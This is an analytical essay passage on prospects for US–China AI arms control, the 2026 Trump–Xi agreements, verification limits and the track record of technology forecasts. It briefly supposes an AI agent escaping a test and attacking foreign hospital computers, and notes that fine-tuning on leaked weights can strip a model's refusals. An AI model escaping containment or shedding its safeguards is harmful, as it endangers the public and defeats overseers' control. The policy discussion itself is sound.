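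David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the United States did. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), divides the blame more evenly between the two governments and concludes that neither would take the risks the other required.

The strongest states gave up much less than the other members in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members agreed never to build any and to let international inspectors check their nuclear plants. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this as a deal between the superpowers to keep the bomb from others.

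In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can't explain the whole difference, since countries with no interest in a bomb had the least reason to stay out. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member, North Korea left and then tested a bomb, and the superpowers kept building more weapons.

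President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons and saw little use for a cheap alternative that poorer states could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, with no provision for inspections. Within about two years the Soviet government, which had helped to negotiate it, set up a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat to develop the weapons in secret. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas tell its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

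Both superpowers also tried to make radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The US Army tested them in Utah around 1950, and the Soviet Union tested missile warheads filled with radioactive liquid. Both had given up by the end of the 1950s, although no treaty required it. In *Death Dust* (2020), Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter explain that the material was difficult to handle and that nuclear weapons were more effective.

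| | Military value | Verification | Main actors | What each side believed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very high | Possible with deep access | Two | The other would exploit the deal | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Very high | Fairly good at declared plants | Two sponsors, many possible builders | More nuclear states would harm both sponsors | Slower spread, but sponsors kept building |
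| Biological Weapons Convention | Doubtful for nuclear powers | Very hard, and no inspections | A few states | Americans saw little value; some Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Radiological weapons | Low | Not needed | Two | Better weapons were available | Both stopped |

### Where AI fits

Washington and Beijing are unlikely to lose interest in AI the way the United States and the Soviet Union lost interest in radiological weapons. Both governments think AI has great military value, and it has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Limits look more feasible because the few companies near the frontier are all American or Chinese and depend on a handful of chip suppliers, so the two governments could do a lot to limit AI by themselves. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can have a copy.

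Another difficulty is that inspectors can't easily tell military uses of AI from civilian ones, and AI is widespread in both the economy and the army. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argues that arms control is hardest when a technology has both of these features.

The beliefs on each side resemble those of 1946. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop American progress because it was far ahead. If both countries froze their best models today, China would remain behind, so Beijing could object much as Moscow did to Baruch's plan. A limit set high enough for China to catch up would remove that objection, but Washington would have to give up its lead.

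A deal like the Non-Proliferation Treaty is easier to imagine, because neither the American nor the Chinese government wants criminals or hostile smaller states to have models that can break into its computers. But China would give up more under such a deal. The leading American companies already keep their best models closed, while Beijing would have to stop the open-weight releases that have won Chinese companies users worldwide.

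### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they promised to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine.

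They dealt with AI more directly in Washington in September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two results. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

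A communication channel for AI incidents could be useful even if neither side limits the technology. Suppose an AI agent escapes a test in one country and attacks hospital computers in the other. A quick call might stop officials from treating an accident as an act of war. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the United States and China had given no start date for their channel and had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

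On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader purpose for the dialogue. He expected it to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange wouldn't limit the technology either, but two governments will struggle to ban a dangerous capability if they can't agree on how to measure it.

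In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that Xi and Trump had reached a more specific agreement, which he described in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second promise is very different, because it would let a general order an attack and leave every choice of target to the drones.

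VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Even a clear rule might change little in practice, because an officer who approves each of a machine's recommendations within seconds is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

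Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had made an agreement that was narrower but stronger in form, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in a written statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it.

Trump, Xi and Putin also met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint declaration. Global Times' *Full text* (2026) has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks, and doesn't mention AI. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* reports that it was unclear at first whether the text was a joint declaration or a Chinese press release. The Kremlin published the same four points, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *Путин, Трамп и Си Цзиньпин приняли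 совместную декларацию*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

| Result | Who put it in writing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Each government separately | Any commitment beyond talks |
| AI incident channel (September) | Each government separately | A start date and a definition of an incident |
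| Memorandum on military crises (September) | China's foreign ministry, as an agreement to sign | Details of its contents |
| Human control of military decisions (November) | Neither government | A text, a definition of "major" and any monitoring |
| Three-power declaration (November) | China and Russia published the joint text | Any mention of AI |

Neither government has announced a signed agreement on AI. The dialogue and the incident channel are the best-supported results, because both governments described them similarly. The agreement on military decisions would matter more than either if both armies kept to it, but the public evidence for it is one American official's account.

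### Autonomous weapons and the Paris Call

Two days after the Shenzhen summit, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin work on international rules for autonomous weapons. They had discussed the subject for 13 years. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts now have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

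Either country could have blocked the decision, but they gave up little by letting the work begin, because they can still reject the result. Two years of drafting may make a strict rule less likely, because a ban becomes harder to negotiate once armies have built their plans around a weapon, as the Pentagon is starting to do with drones.

France led a separate effort with fewer participants. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so some leading American developers have accepted promises that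 their government has not. Trump had told the UN in September that his country "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

### How could a promise be believable?

If Washington did want to promise restraint, China would need a reason to believe it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study this problem for promises about how a country uses AI, rather than how fast it develops the technology. Some people think very powerful AI could let the United States defeat any rival, even a nuclear-armed one. Patell and Guest are unsure this is possible, but a rival might attack first if it feared such a defeat. A believable promise not to threaten other countries' survival would make such an attack less likely.

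Their formal model shows why costly gestures don't solve the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aggressive America would gain 100 by using its advantage to crush China, while a restrained America would gain nothing by it. A preventive war would leave each side 30 worse off, and China will start one unless America makes a costly gesture of goodwill. A restrained America would sacrifice up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive America would sacrifice up to 130, because it would avoid the war and then gain its 100. China therefore can't tell from the gesture which America it faces.

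A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is very large. If the penalty is 20, an aggressive America still gains 80 by breaking its word, and only a penalty of at least 100 would stop it. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be a large enough penalty. A country with overwhelming power could ignore foreign opinion, and its voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary.

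Leaders also change, and so can their aims. Trump has two years left in office. He told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. If the United States had overwhelming power, it might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and its main victim at once. It could also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept measures like these today. Milder ones include giving Congress more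 say over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. Several measures together might be enough, though no single one would be.

Partial reassurance can be enough to keep China from starting a preventive war. Suppose China rates the harm of being crushed at 100 and the harm of a preventive war at 30. War then makes sense only if the chance of being crushed is above 30 percent. China would be crushed only if an overwhelming advantage is possible, the United States gets it, and the United States wants to use it. If Chinese leaders give each step an even chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the total risk is 12.5 percent and they should not attack. If they become certain of the first two steps, the risk rises to 50 percent, and American reassurance would have to lower it by 20 points. Promises of restraint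 are therefore easier to make credible while both sides are still unsure what AI can do.

### Could anyone check?

The main objection to any limit on AI is that a rival couldn't tell whether the other side was keeping to it. Patell and Guest explain that an adversary would have to verify that every powerful system it knows about either lacks the dangerous abilities or reliably refuses to use them, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse, so inspectors who approve a model can't be sure how it will behave later. Ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

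Large data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories because they use a lot of electricity and are visible from space, like the missile launchers that American analysts counted in 1961. But a satellite picture can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or recommending videos.

Better algorithms also make violations easier to hide. Suppose a treaty bans a training run that needs 100,000 chips today. If the computing needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, the run will need about 3,700 chips in three years. At the slower rate that Patel and Han measured, it will need about 14,600. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, unless the treaty also slowed research into better methods. Rivals would have similar trouble verifying the limits that some AI companies have proposed for themselves.

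Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China has a very wide range, which suggests how much outsiders can miss. Inspectors with legal access to factories and data centres would do much better, but governments have good reasons to refuse them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets as well. For AI, Washington might have to let Chinese inspectors into the buildings that hold the models and methods it is trying to keep from China.

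Some engineers have proposed chips with built-in devices that would enforce agreed limits. These chips could reduce the need for outsiders to see anything else. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

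## How well have governments and experts foreseen AI?

A government that wants to forbid a dangerous kind of AI has to act before anyone builds it, so it must rely on a forecast. Chip controls also rely on forecasts, since their value depends on how fast Chinese factories improve. People have made long-range forecasts about technology and world politics for decades, and enough of the dates have now passed to check how accurate the forecasts were.

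### What American intelligence expected

The longest official record is *Global Trends*, a public report that the US National Intelligence Council (NIC) published every four years from 1997. The NIC writes long-term assessments for the government, and most editions of the report looked 15 to 20 years ahead. An official who reads a list of the technologies likely to matter will reasonably treat it as a forecast, although the NIC denied that it was making predictions. In the 2012 edition, it called predicting the future "an impossible feat" and offered a framework for thinking about it instead.

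The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* (2008) listed nine such technologies, including clean coal, biofuels and wearable exoskeletons. AI was not among them and appeared only under service robots, as something advanced robots might contain and as one of the obstacles to building them. A preparatory study, the National Intelligence Council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), also left AI off its shorter list. The NIC thought that robots could disrupt the market for unskilled labour, and Computerworld's *agency sees robots replacing humans service jobs by 2025* (2008) imagined a smiling machine asking customers if they wanted fries. By 2025 AI was writing software, but people were still serving customers in fast-food restaurants.

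The National Intelligence Council (NIC) published *Global Trends 2030* in December 2012, about two months after a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom in AI. The report's chapter on information technology covered big data, social networks and "smart cities". The NIC hoped AI would help people find what they needed in huge data sets, but was unsure whether or how quickly it would. It was more perceptive about drones, warning that terrorists could use civilian ones to deliver explosives. The Islamic State was doing so in Iraq within five years.

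AI was already prominent by 2021, when the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* put it first among the technologies it discussed. The council expected deepfakes, military uses, a race between the United States and China, and a large role for companies, most of which had already begun. Its chart of AI's progress runs from aircraft autopilots and antilock brakes to self-driving cars but omits language models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020. One heading reads "Data Will Be King", but since 2022 governments have competed mainly over chips.

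| Edition | What the NIC expected | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (published 2008) | Robots could disrupt unskilled work | Mostly wrong so far; software came first |
| 2025 | A unified Korea was "likely" by 2025 | Wrong |
| 2025 | China would have the second-largest economy by 2025 | Right, but it happened in 2010 |
| 2030 (published 2012) | Terrorists could turn civilian drones into weapons | Right |
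| 2030 | AI might make big data usable, at an uncertain speed | Too vague to score |
| 2040 (published 2021) | AI will give "strong advantages" to armies that adopt it | Plausible, but nobody defined "strong" |
| 2040 | The arrival of human-level AI is "unclear" | Impossible to get wrong |

Before writing the 2012 edition, the NIC commissioned an academic review of the first four. The reviewers found that the NIC had usually predicted the direction of change correctly, such as China's rise and Russia's decline, but tended to underestimate its speed. The same was true of the forecasts about AI.

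Outside critics were harsher. A Townhall columnist (2012) found it hard to imagine a more mistaken assessment than the 1997 edition and complained that it predicted changes in every nation's "agenda" without defining the word. The Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030* made a similar complaint about "hegemony" in the 2012 edition. Delcroix (2021), in *Towards a More Contested World?*, thought the whole series rather conventional.

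In 2008 the NIC also argued that rivalry between states had caused more of the past century's upheavals than technological change had, while admitting that it had often underestimated technology. But the upheavals it counted were wars, collapsing empires and rising powers, a selection that naturally makes rivalry between states look important. A list that included antibiotics and the internet might have favoured technology.

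### How the series ended

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, cancelled the next edition and closed the Strategic Futures Group, which produced it. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* reports that she was also cutting her office's staff from nearly 2,000 in February to about 1,300.

The official reason, given in a fact sheet from Gabbard's office, is that her team reviewed a draft and concluded that it violated professional standards to promote a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

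Former officials gave a different account, telling the New York Times that the Global Trends report's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the report had ever had a political agenda and called the attack on its staff offensive.

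Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the draft. The official reason combines a complaint about quality with a complaint that the draft contradicted the president's priorities, but a forecast can contradict those priorities and still be sound. A later president may find the series hard to revive, because the staff need months to prepare an edition and usually start under the previous administration.

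The same fact sheet directs IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research fund, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts. In the 2010s IARPA funded the tournaments in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", people who repeatedly predict world events better than almost everyone else. The US government has turned away from some of the research that might have improved the long-range outlook it stopped publishing.

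### Marking forecasts from the 1990s

Some researchers have scored old forecasts for accuracy. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a US Army project and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), making 637 assessments.

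Kott and Perconti judged the forecasts' overall accuracy "quite high" and concluded that such forecasts are good enough to guide research spending. Accuracy differed greatly between information technology and technology with physical effects. An earlier study they cite found a similar divide in forecasts made in 1967 for 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field.

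Another study in their review, by Fye and colleagues (2013), found much less success. Only 14 percent of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 to 39 percent of shorter ones. The results differ partly because the two studies judged success differently. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted date, off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist by 2020.

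For a forecast made in 1996 that a certain weapon would appear in 2020, Fye and colleagues would accept any date from 2013 to 2027, because 30 percent of 24 years is about seven. The forecast would fail their test but pass Kott and Perconti's if the weapon appeared in 2005, and the results would be reversed if it appeared in 2024.

Kott and Perconti were also generous in counting a weapon if any technologically advanced country had tested a prototype, put it on sale or used it experimentally. Most of the assessors gave full marks to the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew, though no army had come to depend on such weapons. This standard is more useful to a research manager who wants to know what will be technically possible than to a general who wants to know which weapons the enemy will use.

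They also removed caveats, so a forecast that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well became a forecast that it would be. This is unfair to a cautious author when the technology fails to appear, but it gives full credit for a guess when it does.

### What a good score can hide

Scoring only the forecasts people made doesn't penalise them for what they left out. Suppose a forecaster names ten important technologies and eight of them arrive, which is 80 percent accuracy. If 40 important technologies arrived in the same period, the forecaster foresaw only 20 percent of them. The NIC's nine technologies of 2008 could fairly get a decent score even though AI was missing from the list.

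Vague forecasts are also hard to assess. Kott and Perconti left out statements such as "growing role of information" because nobody could grade them. Including them and grading them leniently would have raised the average score, since information was bound to play a growing role. Putin's claim that the leader in AI would rule the world, which he has since revised, had no date and no definition of ruling. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that imprecise wording often made them difficult to assess.

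*How good is your batting average?* (Marchio, 2016) describes how early American intelligence analysts held "post-mortems" on important estimates, largely to find gaps in their knowledge. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* describes a more recent method, which scores forecasts that use words instead of numbers. Applied to ten intelligence products, the method showed that the analysts were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as their wording implied.

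A score also needs a baseline. One of the few studies with a 30-year horizon examined 18 predictions about mental health care, half of them that something would happen and half that it would not. Thirteen (72 percent) were right. Coin tosses would get at least that many right about 5 percent of the time, so the result is decent but not overwhelming evidence of skill.

### Twenty-five years in world politics

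*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoided some of these problems by using forecasts originally made as probabilities. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered questions about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

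Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow kinds of change that happen in between 5 and 25 percent of cases over 25 years. They wanted to avoid questions that are hopeless to predict, such as who will be president in 25 years, and ones that are too easy, such as whether Ireland will build a nuclear bomb.

Specialists made more accurate forecasts than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Expertise didn't help with borders in the short run, and accuracy on that subject also fell faster with time. This may be because a bomb takes years of visible work, while a state can break up in months. If so, experts should find AI hardware easier to foresee than AI politics, because a chip factory also takes years to build.

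Many people go wrong on long-range risks because they don't add them up properly. If an event has a probability f of happening in any year, and the years are independent, its probability over T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>T</sup>

An event with a 2 percent chance each year has a 40 percent chance of happening within 25 years. Adding the yearly chances together gives 50 percent, which is too high. Using the yearly figure of 2 percent for the whole period is a worse mistake, and it would make a government neglect a danger that is more likely than not to occur within 35 years.

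Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had few participants, a crude test of expertise and a rushed schedule. The results also depend on how history happened to turn out. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage grew, but it disappeared when they imagined a nuclear war instead.

### The tournament of 2022

Forecasts about AI itself have a shorter but clearer record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and most of the others experts in a relevant field. Many questions looked decades ahead, but some could be scored by 2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports the probability each group gave to the AI results that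 occurred.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent scored 0.95 and the experts' 8.6 percent scored 0.84. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

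Bad luck could explain one surprise, since events with a 2.3 percent chance do sometimes happen, but it is a weaker explanation for four in the same direction. The four are not independent, though, because a model that improves at one of these tests usually improves at the others. The superforecasters may have been hurt by their usual habit of starting from how often things have changed in the past, which works well in world politics but poorly when a technology is speeding up.

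The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had come due, on AI and other subjects. Both also overestimated progress in some areas, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air, so the tournament doesn't show that people generally underestimate technology.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and a warning sign about AI appeared in its first weeks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on benchmarks. They expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. It scored 50.3 percent, almost what they had expected for 2025.

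### Too slow and too fast

Forecasts about AI have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic, most clearly in mathematics. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, but few mathematicians would have said it began a new era.

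By 2016 researchers had become much more cautious. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked them when AI would do mathematical research worthy of the best journals, the median answer was about 43 years, or roughly 2059. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The survey's test was slightly different, because it required AI to do such work routinely and choose its own theorems, but the forecast was still probably decades too late.

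The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has surveyed more than 300 experts since 2025. In its early results, the experts gave about a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. They were far more optimistic about mathematics than the researchers surveyed in 2016, whose median date for AI producing work worthy of the best mathematics journals was almost two decades after 2040.

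Forecasters have more often overestimated how quickly people would put AI to use. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but the company began a small service in Austin in 2025. The NIC's forecast of robots in service jobs was also too early.

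This pattern makes sense if ability and adoption face different obstacles. A laboratory can improve a test score by training a better model, but a hospital that wants to use the model also has to deal with regulators, insurers and its own doctors. The expert panel's forecasts about use may therefore prove more accurate than those about ability. The panel expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. It is too early to tell if this is right.

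### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign policy experts about the distribution and rules of AI, topics the tournaments had mostly not covered. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June, including 237 from people who answered every section.

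Respondents placed the world of 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100, running from two or three actors able to build frontier AI to dozens. Forty-six percent expected capability to stay concentrated and 54 percent expected it to spread. Only a tenth chose a number between 40 and 60, so an average would describe a world that few respondents expected.

The other scale measured the coherence of governance, from competing national frameworks to common rules with enforcement. Here they largely agreed, with more than 80 percent putting coherence below 50 and a median of 29.

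Brandt and Segal also asked which events would change the outcome.

| Event | Effect on who can build frontier AI | Effect on governance |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident | Concentrates it (over 60%) | More coherent (over 70%) |
| A state nationalises a leading laboratory | Concentrates it (over 60%) | – |
| Major open-source release | Spreads it (over 65%) | – |
| Developing countries pool their computing power | Spreads it (over 65%) | – |
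| US–China conflict | Concentrates it (53%) | More fragmented (53%) |
| Binding international treaty | Concentrates it (43%) | More coherent (over 70%) |
| Large protests | Little effect (54%) | More coherent (44%), little effect (35%) |

Governments control some of these events, such as nationalisation and a treaty, but accidents are unplanned. A plurality of respondents thought that an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules for many countries. Nearly 70 percent expected the leading laboratories to gain more political leverage than any other nonstate actor. Only 5 percent thought domestic institutions were keeping up with AI.

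The survey's sample limits what one can conclude from it. The council recruited its own members and those of partner institutes, and 84 percent of those who gave a location were in North America. About 3 percent were in East Asia, so the survey contains very little Chinese opinion on a question that depends heavily on China. Seventy-three percent rated themselves familiar with international relations, but only 39 percent with AI.

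Older respondents were less likely to expect concentration. Sixty-one percent of those aged 35 to 49 expected it, as did 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64, but only 32 percent of those aged 65 and over, the largest group. About 57 percent of respondents under 65 expected concentration, so the small overall majority for diffusion depends on the age mix of the people who answered.

People on both sides of this split can read the same research and news, yet they picture opposite worlds less than ten years away. Some may disagree only about what counts as the frontier, since dozens of countries could have excellent AI while two or three companies had something better. The rest seem to disagree about how the technology itself works, for example about whether making models larger will keep improving them, and that kind of disagreement is a sign of deep uncertainty.

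Their agreement about governance is better grounded, because there is so little binding international law on AI to build on. But experts can agree and be wrong. In 2022, superforecasters and AI experts both thought it very unlikely that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, yet AI systems reached gold-medal standard that year.

### Foreseeing the technology and foreseeing the policy

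Most of these studies test whether people can foresee what engineers will build. Kott and Perconti deliberately excluded politics, because whether an army fields a weapon depends on wars and governments as well as on science. The high scores they gave technology forecasts are therefore little reason to trust forecasts of who will have AI, how they will use it or what rules will apply.

Experts have a worse record of predicting policy. In Tetlock's earlier research, they had trouble beating simple base rates when they predicted policy changes and leadership turnover. For example, if a government has reversed a policy twice in 20 years, the base rate is 10 percent a year. Experts who had spent their careers studying a government often predicted no better than this kind of base rate.

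Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been wrong about the speed of progress, and extrapolating past trends would have corrected part of the error. Government decisions rarely follow such trends. To predict in early 2021 how many American chips Chinese companies could buy in 2026, an analyst would have had to foresee Biden's controls of October 2022, Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200 and Beijing's decision to keep most H200s out. In spring 2021, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) correctly predicted rivalry over technology, but that rivalry was compatible with many other policies, including China buying every chip it could get.

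Policy forecasts can also change the events they describe. Belief in a missile gap that didn't exist contributed to build-ups on both sides. President Kennedy's fear that nuclear weapons would spread to many more countries didn't come true, perhaps partly because governments shared it and acted. A forecast that China will overtake the United States in AI might likewise lead Washington to tighten its controls, which could then keep the forecast from coming true.

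Even a few weeks can be too far ahead to foresee what a government will do. The Council on Foreign Relations was still collecting answers to its survey on the governance of AI in 2035 when, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's letter made Anthropic withdraw Fable. Anyone who had completed the survey in May had done so without knowing this would happen.

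## How can a government choose when it cannot predict?

In 2026 Washington had to decide whether Chinese companies could buy or rent American chips, although nobody knew how capable AI would be in five years. The usual approach is to agree on the most likely future and pick the policy that suits it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this can go wrong. Officials may argue over the forecast instead of deciding what to do, or they may agree on a forecast and choose a policy that fails if that forecast is wrong.

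A government that cannot predict the future can look for a policy that does reasonably well in many different futures. Researchers at RAND developed the best-known version of this idea, and RAND has proposed organising American national security planning around this kind of robustness instead of forecasting.

### Eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman offer a version that officials can work through on paper. They ask three questions, about superintelligence, copying and China's intentions, and the possible answers combine to give the eight worlds below. Beijing can decide whether to race, but the other two answers depend mainly on the technology.

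| AI progress | Catching up | China | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten chip controls as far as possible and consider an emergency national programme |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, and slow down if safety requires it |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier while building cyber and biological defences |
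| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Hold back, or use a short lead to strengthen defences |
| Levels off | Hard | Racing | Keep the controls, fund long-term research and get American systems into use early |
| Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to work on safety and spread the benefits |
| Levels off | Easy | Racing | Compete to spread AI abroad, perhaps by giving safe models away |
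| Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

Officials start with the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. Then they check how the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds, and whether they could reverse the policy. Sullivan and Feldman want the government to have a plan ready for all eight worlds.

The three answers influence each other, so officials can't multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. Whether China races depends partly on how fast its leaders think AI is advancing and how hard they expect it would be to catch up. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing almost immediately. American policy can also change the answers.

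The table is most useful for showing what people disagree about. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which Washington tightens chip controls and one in which it doesn't. Both assume that transformative AI has arrived, which is partly why American policy looks decisive in them. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, opposes denying China chips. It assumes that no single threshold in AI gives a decisive advantage and that followers catch up within two or three months, much faster than most measurements suggest. The two sides would probably agree much more about export controls if they agreed about the technology.

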